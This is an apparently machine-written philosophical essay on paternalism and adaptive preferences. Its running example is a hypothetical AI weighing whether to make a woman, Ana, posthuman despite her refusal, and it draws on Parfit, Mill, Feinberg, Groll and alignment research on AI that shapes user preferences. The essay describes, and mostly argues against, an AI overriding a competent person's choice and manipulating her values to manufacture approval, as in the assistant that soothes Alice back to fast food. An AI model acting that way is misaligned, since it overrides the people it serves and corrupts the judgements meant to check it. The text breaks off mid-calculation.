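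Harman treats future gladness as evidence that a choice is good, though other facts can defeat that evidence. She was going to be glad about her paper because working on it was the better option. Gladness doesn't support a choice this way if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Her example of joining the Army Reserves is the closest to Ana's case. The recruit doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority. In the army he would become tough and respectful, and he would come to value those traits. Harman argues that he can't conclude from this that he should join.

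At least two of these defeaters probably apply to posthuman Ana. She would love people Ana hasn't met, and she might not be able to identify with a woman who had stayed human. Human Ana would also be glad because of love, having grown old with her sister. But Ana already loves her sister, so by Harman's argument she can reasonably prefer that future now.

On Harman's analysis, Ana's later approval wouldn't show that the change is good for her, so the AI would need some other evidence. But the analysis doesn't prove that staying human is better for her either. We can see that the fourteen-year-old should wait because we know a good deal about how early motherhood affects people's lives, and nobody has comparable knowledge of posthuman life.

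### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by whether people get what they want. On their view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. He contrasts the fox, who adjusts without noticing, with a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want what he can have.

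If Ana can't return from posthuman life, she might come to dislike human life in the same way. Her rating of 1 for going back could be an accurate judgement or a way of coping with being unable to return. An AI that made the change irreversible would help produce the approval it had predicted.

Some adaptation is harmless. *On Preferentism* (2025), a post on the blog Dear Future Historians, gives the example of its writer, who is 1.62 metres tall and asthmatic, and so prefers jogging and yoga to a career in professional basketball. According to the post, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticises only "inappropriately adaptive" preferences, which people form under adverse conditions and which don't contribute to their well-being when satisfied. Unjust institutions can use such preferences as an excuse, because people who have never known fair treatment may come to prefer things as they are.

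Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) similarly defines inappropriately adaptive preferences as ones that conflict with basic flourishing. Khader adds that people might give up such preferences if they examined them and lived in better conditions. But she doesn't conclude that these people can't choose for themselves. She wants outsiders to work out with them what a better life would be. This would give Ana some protection against an AI that called her wish adaptive and then ignored her.

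### Is the wish to remain human an adaptation?

Ana's wish is open to the same suspicion. Everyone she has known has aged, and she learned to love human life when no other kind was available. Perhaps people praise a normal lifespan because they have never been able to have a longer one.

The origin of the wish isn't enough to discredit it. Ana loves her sister because they grew up together, and she could never compare her with other possible sisters. If we dismissed every attachment formed without alternatives, we would dismiss most of what people care about. Nussbaum's definition doesn't settle the matter either. If ordinary human limits count as adverse conditions, then everyone alive formed their preferences under adverse conditions, including people who want to become posthuman because they are afraid to die. And we would already need to know which life is better for Ana to decide whether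 staying human contributes to her well-being.

The fox's opinion of the grapes depends on whether he can reach them. To test for the same effect in people, a researcher could tell half of a group of volunteers that a safe longevity drug is ten years away and the other half that biology rules it out. If the second half see much less to like in a long life, adaptation is probably at work. For Ana, we could check whether her 2 rises once the offer is real. If it doesn't, her view is less likely to be an adaptation, although a long habit of disliking something can outlast its cause.

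How Ana describes posthuman life also matters. The fox can console himself only by believing that the grapes are sour. Ana's wish is more suspect if she insists, without evidence, that every posthuman must be bored and lonely. But if she can speak well of posthuman life and still want to grow old with her sister, she probably isn't consoling herself.

She could also examine why she has the wish. Brandt's abstract in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, eds., 1998) lists defects a person might find this way. Her preference might come from a passing mood, a teacher's suggestion, a false belief, or a generalisation from abnormal cases. For example, Ana might dread a long life because her grandfather had dementia for his last ten years. If her dread fades when she reflects that posthumans don't get dementia, she has found a defect in her preference.

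### Why adding up satisfied desires rewards making new ones

*Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that we can satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit the preference or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Parfit describes a case that shows what can happen if we allow both. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections will give you no pleasure, and the rest of your day will be the same as before.

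You would rather not become an addict, and you would always regret it if you did. But a summative theory, as Parfit calls it, measures how well your life goes by adding up your satisfied desires and subtracting the frustrated ones, with stronger desires counting for more. Suppose your wish not to be an addict, together with your later regret, counts for −100 over the year, and each morning's satisfied desire for the drug counts for 3. The mornings add up to 1,095, so the theory implies that the drug has improved your year by 995 points. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

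We can't solve this problem by ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in severe pain desperately wants it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored it, we would have to say that her pain can't be bad for her.

Parfit instead prefers global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life or a substantial part of it. The addict's global preference is to be free of the drug, and he took the morning cravings into account when he formed it. Parfit also imagines choosing between fifty years of great happiness and achievement and an endless life that is always barely worth living. A summative theory would rank the endless life higher, because its small satisfactions would eventually add up to more. He would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he had, so a global theory ranks them higher.

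A global theory works in these examples because the person has the same global preference in both lives, which Ana doesn't. We could make Parfit's case more like hers by changing the drug so that it also makes people passionately glad to be addicts. Your present preference not to be addicted would be fairly weak, and your later preference for addiction would be very strong. If we then followed Parfit's suggestion about *King Lear* and went by the stronger preference, the injection would again count as a benefit. So a global theory protects people from having cravings forced on them, but not if their opinion of the cravings is changed too.

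The problem extends beyond drugs and deception. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that would replace the philosopher Richard Arneson's desires and attachments with ones he could satisfy better. His new beliefs would be accurate and his new relationships would be real. If lifetime satisfaction is all that matters, he should take the pill, however much he loves the people he would stop caring about.

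Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, examines four principles for combining satisfied desires into a measure of well-being. Three of them imply that creating and satisfying a new desire is good for a person, even if the desire is trivially satisfied. For example, an AI could presumably give Ana a strong desire for seven to remain a prime number. That desire would always be satisfied, so on these principles she would be better off. Hemmerich considers the fourth principle implausible for other reasons.

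### Fehige's alternative

John Rawls objected that theories based on desire would make it reasonable to swap one's desires for others whenever this produced more satisfaction. Brian Barry replied that this follows only if the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible. The aim could instead be to satisfy whatever desires people have, which gives no reason to add new ones.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a view of this kind, which he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, and having a frustrated one is worse than either. *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* explains the reasoning behind such views. Interests give us reasons to satisfy them, but no reason to create them. This explains why it would be no favour to make someone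 crave a drug and then supply it.

We can see how the view applies to Ana by giving her desires of equal strength and, to begin with, counting only those she has after the choice:

| Option | Satisfied desires | Frustrated desires | Satisfied minus frustrated | Frustration only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays human | 15 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Becomes posthuman | 990 | 10 | 980 | −10 |
| Keeps one easy desire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

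Becoming posthuman is by far the best option if satisfying a desire counts as a benefit. But if only frustration counts, it is the worst, because the 990 satisfied desires add nothing and Ana has five more frustrated ones. On that view, the AI can't justify the change by how much she later approves of it.

But on the same count, the best option is to remove nearly all of Ana's desires and leave one that is easy to satisfy. The count also gives no reason to keep her wish to remain human. If she is going to stay human, the wish will be satisfied, and erasing it painlessly makes nothing better or worse. If she is going to become posthuman anyway, erasing it first would be an improvement, because the wish would otherwise be frustrated.

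The result changes if desires can still be frustrated after a person has lost them. Suppose becoming posthuman or having only one easy desire would mean losing all 20 of Ana's present desires, and each lost desire counts as frustrated. Becoming posthuman then scores −30 and having only one easy desire scores −20, while staying human still scores −5. So antifrustrationism permits an AI to erase Ana's wish only if lost desires don't count as frustrated.

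Antifrustrationism also has an awkward consequence for welcome changes. If someone with no interest in music comes to love it, the view implies that she gains nothing from the new desire itself. Fehige could reply that she already wanted an interesting life and that music satisfies that desire. This reply works for Harsanyi's lonely man, who wants to become someone who cares about others. It is less convincing for people who find a great love they had never thought of looking for.

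### Does an abandoned wish still count?

Many abandoned desires seem to give no one a reason to fulfil them. Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he no longer wants to at fifty, he has no reason to ride one. In Brandt's harder example, a man who has rejected religion for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed, but as he is dying, he weakens and asks for one. Some people would call the priest because that is what he wants now, and others would feel that calling the priest betrayed him. The instructions people write for their care in case they develop dementia raise similar doubts.

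In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes the many desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to do it only if you still feel like swimming by then. But Parfit also imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice, and wanting the city to survive even if he later stops caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop caring. It is unclear whether he still has a reason to send money.

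It also matters how a person loses a desire. If Parfit stopped supporting Venice because he decided that old buildings aren't worth saving, he could rationally ignore his earlier desire, because he now rejects the ideal behind it. But people often lose desires without changing their minds about what is valuable. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. Later he thought just as highly of poetry but had no desire to write any. Most people would find it hard to believe that he had a strong reason to start writing poems because he had wanted to for so long.

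An AI could find out which kind of wish Ana has by asking whether she wants to remain human even if she later stops wanting to. If she says she wants to be human only for as long as she enjoys it, there is no reason to respect the wish once it is gone. If she says yes, as Parfit did about Venice, there might still be a reason. But the example of the poet suggests that posthuman Ana would have little reason to go back for the sake of a wish she no longer has.

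This helps the AI less than it might seem to. The adult Parfit had no reason to write poems, but that wouldn't have justified drugging him at fifteen to stop him from wanting to be a poet. He drifted away from poetry without anyone pushing him. Ana still has her wish while the AI is deciding whether to erase it, so the AI can't treat the wish as abandoned just because it is about to make her abandon it.

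Ana also doesn't have to give her predicted values the same weight as her present ones. Parfit uses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he thinks those later values are worthless, he can't rationally treat them as equal to his present ones. He should defer to his later self only if he expects to become wiser, and in that case, Parfit says, he has in effect already changed his mind. If he expects his judgement to get worse, he should trust what he thinks now. Parfit gives the example of poets, many of whom make worse choices each time they select their best poems for a new edition.

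### When later approval is evidence

Posthuman Ana would more likely be a wiser judge, rather than just a different one, if she could still explain what she loved about human life.

To count as evidence, a changed person's approval also has to depend on how good her life is. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that posthuman life is better for people like her, and she hears from one changed person who is glad. If the process makes 95% of people glad whether their lives improve or get worse, Ana has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. If it makes 95% of people glad when their lives improve but only 20% when they get worse, she should move to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. The 970 satisfied people could have come from either kind of process.

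We could test whether the procedure produces approval regardless of the result by looking at changes that went wrong. Some people might have come out with damaged memories, or found that none of their friends could talk to them any more. If these people are just as glad as everyone else, it probably does. If they complain, the others' approval is stronger evidence that the change was good for them.

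Finally, the change should be reversible. People who can return have less need to persuade themselves that they were right to leave. But a low return rate wouldn't prove much, because posthuman Ana would rate going back at 1 even if the change had made her worse off. A temporary trial, like the month with a memory aid, would be a better test if it restored her human feelings at the end and left her memories of posthuman life as intact as possible. If she then asks to be posthuman again, for reasons she would have understood before the trial, her approval is good evidence. If she is glad to be human again, and would be just as glad to be posthuman after another switch, her approval isn't evidence of which life is better for her.

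## When may a person be overruled for their own good?

Suppose that people in the trials who spend a month as posthumans and then return to being human ask to be posthuman again, for reasons they would have understood beforehand. The AI correctly concludes that the change would be good for Ana. Ana has heard all of this and still says no. She is making a mistake, but people often make mistakes about their own good, such as marrying the wrong person or turning down a better job, and a neighbour who foresees the mistake doesn't gain the right to prevent it. The AI still has to show that it may overrule her.

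### The unsafe bridge

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic case against it. He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason.

Mill allows some interference. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this takes away no real liberty, because liberty means doing what you want, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man might cross safely, the bystander should warn him and let him go on, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think.

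Ana's case differs from that of the man on the unsafe bridge, though an AI might liken them on the grounds that she doesn't want to miss the better life. The man would turn back as soon as he heard about the bridge, because he already wants to stay alive. Ana has heard the forecast and, given the aims she already has, still prefers to stay where she is. The AI also has years to talk to her.

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill. The utilitarian one is that interference in people's private choices usually does more harm than good, largely because each person knows her own feelings and circumstances best. Dworkin points out that this supports only a presumption against interfering. An AI that knew Ana better than she knew herself could rebut it. The other argument is that choosing for oneself has value whatever the result.

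Dworkin thinks that even the appeal to free choice permits some paternalism. Mill wouldn't enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to end it. This exception doesn't extend to changing Ana, even if an AI argues that she would be freer as a posthuman because she would have far more options. Mill was refusing to help someone give up his freedom, and Ana isn't asking for such help.

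### Is any choice about posthuman life voluntary?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg built on the bridge case in *Harm to Self* (1986). Paternalism is soft when it interferes with a choice that isn't properly voluntary, and hard when it overrides a competent person who knows what she is doing. Ignorance, pressure, drugs and strong passing emotions all make a choice less voluntary, and hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary. Feinberg therefore asks whether a choice is voluntary enough, and sets a higher standard the more dangerous and irrevocable the choice is.

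Most people accept soft paternalism, but it seems to have an alarming consequence here:

1. Others may override a choice that isn't voluntary enough.
2. A choice isn't voluntary enough if the person doesn't know what the options are like.
3. No human knows what posthuman life is like.
4. So others may override any human's choice about posthuman life.

This applies both to people who accept the change and to people who refuse it. Suppose Ben has wanted to be posthuman since childhood. An AI could change Ana, turn Ben away, and claim that it had never interfered with a voluntary choice.

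The same four steps would let a government decide who has children, since nobody knows before having a child what it will be like to be a parent. Step 2 wrongly treats knowing that you are ignorant as the same thing as having a false belief. The man on the bridge wrongly thinks it will hold. If he knew that he couldn't see the bridge for fog, and stayed on the bank for that reason, he would be making no error that a bystander could correct. If he went on anyway, he would be gambling. Ana is like the man who stays and Ben is like the man who goes on, and both know that they are ignorant.

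Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, goes further and argues that people have a moral right to make such choices and discover for themselves who they will become. On this view, not knowing the outcome is part of what makes the choice valuable, because otherwise there would be nothing to discover. Akhlaghi told the University of Cambridge that it matters to be able to see the person you have become as the product of your own decisions. Posthuman Ana couldn't see herself that way if an AI had changed her by force. The duty not to interfere can be outweighed, for example by the need to prevent a murder. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, accept that Akhlaghi has an important point but think that his new right only obscures it. An ordinary right to run one's own life would probably protect Ana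 just as well.

Someone who accepts all four steps must still say what overriding a choice involves. The bystander turns the man back and tells him about the bridge, but doesn't carry him off to a better town. Soft paternalism gives people time to find out what they are doing, which for Ben might mean a waiting period and a reversible trial. Ana's refusal leaves everything as it was, so there is nothing to delay while she learns more.

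Feinberg's sliding standard also favours Ana, since becoming posthuman may be irrevocable and she can reconsider a refusal every morning. An AI might object that refusing is the dangerous choice, because she forgoes 40 points a year and will die at about 85. But failing to gain something isn't usually a harm. Someone who doesn't buy the winning lottery ticket is no worse off than before. Her death is a more serious concern, because a refusal at 84 may be final. That is a reason to ask her again at 84 and take great care that she understands the question, but it doesn't justify changing her at 40.

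An AI could also claim that humans aren't competent to decide about posthuman life, just as small children aren't competent to decide about school. But as Bromwich and Millum (2026) explain in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, only competent people can waive their claims against interference by giving consent. If the AI were right, Ben couldn't consent to the change either, and the AI would have to decide for everyone, as parents do for small children.

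Gerald Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise. He calls this future-oriented consent, and it resembles the AI's forecast that Ana will be glad. But children grow up whether or not their parents make them go to school, and as adults they can complain about having been made to go, as many do. If the procedure itself causes Ana's gratitude, the AI has produced the consent that was supposed to justify its decision.

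### Why a wiser helper might have to defer

If Ana's refusal is competent and voluntary enough, changing her would be hard paternalism. Groll (2018) argues in *Paternalism and Rights* that hard paternalism always involves a wrong, though other considerations may sometimes outweigh that wrong. In his example, Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her away from tonight's concert.

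This might be wrong only because the keys belong to Fatima, so Groll changes the case. Fatima can now get to the concert only in Rob's car, and Rob hides his own keys. He is entitled to keep his car at home, but Groll thinks he still wrongs her, because he acts purely for her good without caring whether she has authorised him to. In Groll's view, competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for the sake of their own good. If Fatima were ten, she would have no such right, and her father could keep her at home.

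Groll argues that this right doesn't forbid surprise parties and gifts, because people normally authorise such kindness implicitly. He adds that most donors to a charity would hesitate if they learned that nobody wanted the help. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, objects to the right itself, and one could think that Rob may keep his car at home for any reason he likes. Ana doesn't need such a controversial right, because her body and mind belong to her at least as much as Fatima's keys belong to Fatima.

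Groll argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that we can also do what someone wants, because she wants it, and still fail to respect her. Suppose Bob, in hospital after a stroke, refuses a feeding tube that his doctor says he needs. One doctor might weigh the medical benefits against Bob's distress and his wishes, find that the wishes just tip the balance, and leave the tube out. Another might leave it out because the decision is Bob's. This second doctor treats Bob's will as what Groll calls "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the matter however the other considerations add up.

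The AI that subtracted 200 points for Ana's fear and struggle was reasoning like the doctor who weighs costs against benefits. If it had subtracted 20,000 points, it would have left her alone until someone invented a sedative good enough to prevent the fear and struggle, and then it would have changed her. Giving her wish more points wouldn't fix this, because a large enough benefit could always outweigh it.

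Seana Shiffrin's account, which Groll quotes, puts more weight on the helper's attitude. For Shiffrin, A treats B paternalistically when four things are true:

- A aims to affect B or something within B's legitimate control.
- A substitutes A's own judgement or agency for B's.
- The matter concerns B's own interests, or is otherwise B's to decide.
- A does this because A regards its own judgement or agency as in some respect better than B's, or likely to be.

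An AI that changed Ana for her own good would meet all four of Shiffrin's conditions. It couldn't defend itself by proving that its judgement was better, because acting on that belief is part of what makes the behaviour paternalistic. The definition also covers omissions, so an AI that refused to help Ben because it thought it knew better might be treating him paternalistically.

### What deference costs

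A welfarist, who thinks that what ultimately matters is how well people's lives go, will find this hard to accept. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the basic argument for paternalism: if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. He describes two liberal objections. Permitting paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run, and it may violate a right to autonomy whatever its results.

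The practical objection weakens as the helper learns more. Suppose a person who is overruled gains 40 points if the helper is right, loses 40 if the helper is wrong, and loses another 8 to distress either way. If the helper is right with probability *p*, she gains 40*p* − 40(1 − *p*) − 8, or 80*p* − 48, points on average. She would lose 8 points on average if overruled by an official who is right half the time, and would break even with one who is right 60% of the time. With a helper who is right 95% of the time, she would gain 28 points on average, and she misses out on that gain each time they disagree and the helper defers to her.

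The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold write that, for safety's sake, we should want very powerful machines to be ethically better than we are, and that such machines might guide us to a much better world. But the machines might also fence us in so skilfully that we didn't notice, and Price and Vold ask whether we want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo". They point out that not every loss of freedom is bad, and that nobody misses the freedom to keep slaves. But unlike Ana's refusal, keeping slaves harms others.

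Societies already respect some choices even when they lead to death. In many countries, a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if the doctors are certain that she will die without it. More medical knowledge hasn't weakened this right, although it has made the consequences of respecting it clearer. People do accept seat-belt laws, which are hard paternalism for drivers who understand the risk. But wearing a seat belt is a small inconvenience that leaves a driver free to go wherever she likes, whereas changing Ana would alter what she lives for.

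The welfarist's calculation also has a gap. The AI may be 95% accurate at forecasting how Ana will rate her life, but its disagreement with her isn't about the forecast. To be "right" in the formula's sense, it would have to know whose ratings should count and how a point on the later scale compares with one on hers. If it has only an even chance of being right about that, overruling her loses 8 points on average, however good its forecasts are. The welfarist reply is therefore much stronger for Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine, than for Ana. But Ron would change his mind if someone told him about the mistake, so there would be no need to overrule him.

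### Nudges and the changed judge

The AI could nudge people instead of forcing them. A nudge steers people without taking away any options, for example by reminding them, warning them or setting a default they can opt out of. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea, hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a nudge to a satnav, which is paternalistic because it is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver still picks the destination.

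This standard works well when people know what they want. *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text reminders. In another example, Ted wants to give up smoking but succeeds only when cigarette packets start to carry pictures of diseased lungs. Such people seem to be common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, 70% said they did.

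Mary is harder to help because she likes whichever health plan is her default and stays in it, whether it has low premiums and thin coverage or is expensive with generous coverage. Either default makes her better off as judged by herself, so planners can't use that standard to choose between them. Sunstein thinks they must then ask directly which plan is better for her welfare, or look at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. He still finds the standard useful because it rules out any plan she would dislike. But he is uneasy about nudges that succeed by altering what people want, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

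Other critics doubt that people have the stable judgements the standard needs. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the standard, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein correct people's choices by appeal to "purified" preferences, although behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options to purify.

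In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply Mary's problem to whole lives. They argue that the standard gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think measuring welfare directly might settle the matter, despite serious questions about whether the two lives can be compared at all.

Unlike Mary, Ana had a clear preference before anyone intervened. If her judgement beforehand is the one that counts, the standard clearly requires leaving her alone. It becomes indeterminate only if we ask her afterwards, and even then it favours neither life. Sunstein also describes Jonathan, who enjoyed phoning friends while driving until he saw some vivid warnings, and is now glad he stopped. His later judgement deserves our trust because the warnings were about a real danger and he already wanted to stay alive. Nothing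 comparable supports posthuman Ana's judgement over present Ana's.

Somebody still has to set the defaults. If a company enrolled everyone in the first of thirty upgrades and let them opt out, many people would probably stay enrolled and say they were happy, as Mary does. If it enrolled no one, many would be just as happy unenrolled. Both groups would approve, so their approval doesn't show which default is better. But the company has a good reason to prefer leaving people unaltered, because they can still sign up later.

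### When earlier and later selves disagree

Families and courts already have to choose between a person's earlier and later wishes, for example when someone has dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries without keeping her place and painted the same picture repeatedly, and a medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposes that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

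Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the document. People have experiential interests, in enjoying things, and critical interests, in their lives going well by their own standards. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but he thinks she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view still has authority.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents may know very little about living with dementia, and can't revise them once they find out. Margo is happy now, and the document would let her die for the sake of standards she no longer understands. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many patients keep more of their mental abilities than Dworkin allows. One man with Alzheimer's disease looked down on the games at his day centre but took pride in helping with a research project. He could still value things, even if he needed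 help to act on his values, and Jaworska thinks this is enough to give him a claim to respect.

Ana resembles the earlier Margo, who didn't want a life in which she would later be content. But disease had already changed Margo, and her doctors had to choose between her earlier written wishes and a living patient, while Ana's AI has to decide whether to create the later self. Dworkin would presumably respect Ana's refusal, because she is competent and speaking for herself. Dresser favours the later Margo because she already exists and would lose her life, whereas no posthuman Ana exists yet who could lose anything.

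The same arguments would stop helping Ana after the change. Suppose she had signed a directive asking to be made human again if anyone changed her, and posthuman Ana objected. Dworkin gives authority to the earlier self because the later one has lost the capacity to judge, but posthuman Ana would judge at least as well as Ana does. A directive would therefore be weak protection, so Ana needs her refusal to count before the change.

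A Dutch case shows how far a court may go in following an earlier wish. A 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease had written, while still competent, that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a home for people with dementia. In 2016 her doctor secretly put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she stirred during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may act on such a written request when the patient can no longer express her will, provided the case meets the law's other conditions, including that the patient is suffering unbearably.

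This ruling would not justify an AI in changing Ana while she struggled. The Dutch doctor overrode a patient's resistance to carry out what she had asked for when competent, and Ana has asked for the opposite. The ruling is closer to Ben's case. Suppose he signs up for all thirty upgrades, tells the AI to ignore him if he panics, and begs it to stop at the tenth. By analogy with the Dutch patient, the AI could continue only if Ben had lost the ability to form a will of his own. After ten upgrades he would probably be thinking more clearly than when he signed, so the AI should stop.

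In Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman, from *Reasons and Persons*, the man is competent both when he is young and when his values have changed. As a young socialist, he will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her, and asks her to regard the man who begs as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that the middle-aged man can't release her from a promise she made to the young one.

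Like the nobleman, Ana expects to change her mind and doesn't regard the change as an improvement, but she asks for much less. He wants to bind a man who will exist and will want his land back, while she only asks that nobody turn her into someone with other wishes. The story also suggests that if an AI had promised Ana not to change her, it couldn't change her and then ask posthuman Ana to release it from the promise. The AI would be in a worse position than the nobleman's wife, who did nothing to make him lose his ideals.

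If a later self is nearly another person, perhaps the rule about harm to others in Mill's *On Liberty* applies even within a single life. The bioethicist Dominic Wilkinson has proposed this and calls it "identity-relative paternalism". On his view, when someone is only weakly connected to her future self, we may prevent her from doing to that self what we could prevent her from doing to somebody else. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) describes Mill's rule as "almost axiomatic in bioethics", so extending it this way is a natural move. The proposal might justify stopping Ben from buying a cheap upgrade that would probably leave a distant successor in pain for centuries. But it doesn't justify forcing the change on Ana, because if she stays human, the posthuman who would have enjoyed the change never exists and Ana hasn't harmed her.

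### Machines designed for flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI that actively supports human flourishing, as well as following instructions and avoiding harm. The team includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who write in their own names. The researchers argue that satisfying preferences isn't enough, because users may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to real understanding. They admit that a system built to improve people's lives could easily become paternalistic, especially if it steered users towards hidden ideas about the good life.

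Their model is the relationship between a client and a lawyer or doctor. The client benefits from the expert's knowledge but keeps the final choice, an arrangement they call "scaffolded autonomy". They distinguish consented guidance, where a user authorises the system to align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. It would be consented guidance if Ted asked the system to argue with him whenever he tried to order cigarettes. It would be imposition if the system decided on its own that he should take up running and kept steering him towards it.

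Ana has authorised nothing of the kind, and her refusal already fits her higher-order goals, so on this account an AI has no licence to guide her towards posthuman life. A vaguer authorisation would be harder to interpret. Suppose she asks a system at 40 to help her grow, and renews the arrangement every year. It encourages her curiosity, finds her more adventurous friends and praises her for trying new things. At 50 she asks for the first upgrade. She consented every year, but from the second year on, the guidance had already partly shaped the person giving consent.

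Laukkonen and colleagues leave three questions open: when an AI may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, what it should do if its assessment contradicts what she says she wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing. They argue more firmly that any centralised attempt to define the good life will collapse into paternalism or authoritarianism, so they want communities and competing providers to offer many different value systems on top of shared models. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and users could switch if they disliked the results.

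This kind of competition would make it harder for one company to impose its idea of a good life on everyone. It would protect Ana less well from the provider she picked at 40. She would be free to leave at 50, but ten years of its guidance would have helped form the values she used to decide.

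## What does an AI do when it can change the preferences it serves?

An AI can change someone's values even if nobody intends it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Training rewarded the assistant for making her satisfied later on, and soothing her worries about her health does this better than urging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

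Most methods for getting AI systems to do what people want assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues work out what happens if preferences change and the system can influence them.

### Decisions when preferences can change

Researchers usually model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations that can arise;
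- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function, which gives each step a number.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a certain number of steps, called the horizon. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be which rooms are dirty, the action might be choosing which room to clean next, and the reward might be one point per clean room. A clean kitchen is worth one point regardless of what the robot did earlier.

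In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person can also be in different states, which Carroll and colleagues call cognitive states, and each has its own reward function. The transition function covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change both her circumstances and the standards by which she judges them. Cognitive states include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them.

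We can use any of the reward functions to score any step, including steps the person takes while she has a different one. Posthuman life scores 2 by Ana's human values, and human life would score 1 by her posthuman values. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all the reward functions she could come to have. Someone then has to decide which reward functions count.

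In their main example, an AI can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob now rates a step at 10 if the AI leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates a step with conspiracy theories at 100 and a step without them at −100. Treating Bob's values as just another fact about the world and writing a single reward function that takes them into account doesn't resolve the ambiguity about which values the AI should serve, because we would still have to decide how much each set of values should count.

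### Ana over ten periods

Suppose Ana's AI has ten periods and three options. It can leave her alone. It can make her posthuman at the start, which changes her values after the first period. Or it can show her films, in every period, that intensify her love of human life. The films are slightly tedious and take a point off each period she watches them, but after the first period they raise her rating of human life from 10 to 60 for as long as she keeps watching.

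By her initial values, the totals are:

- Leaving her alone: 10 × 10 = 100
- Making her posthuman: 10 × 2 = 20
- Showing her the films: 10 × 9 = 90

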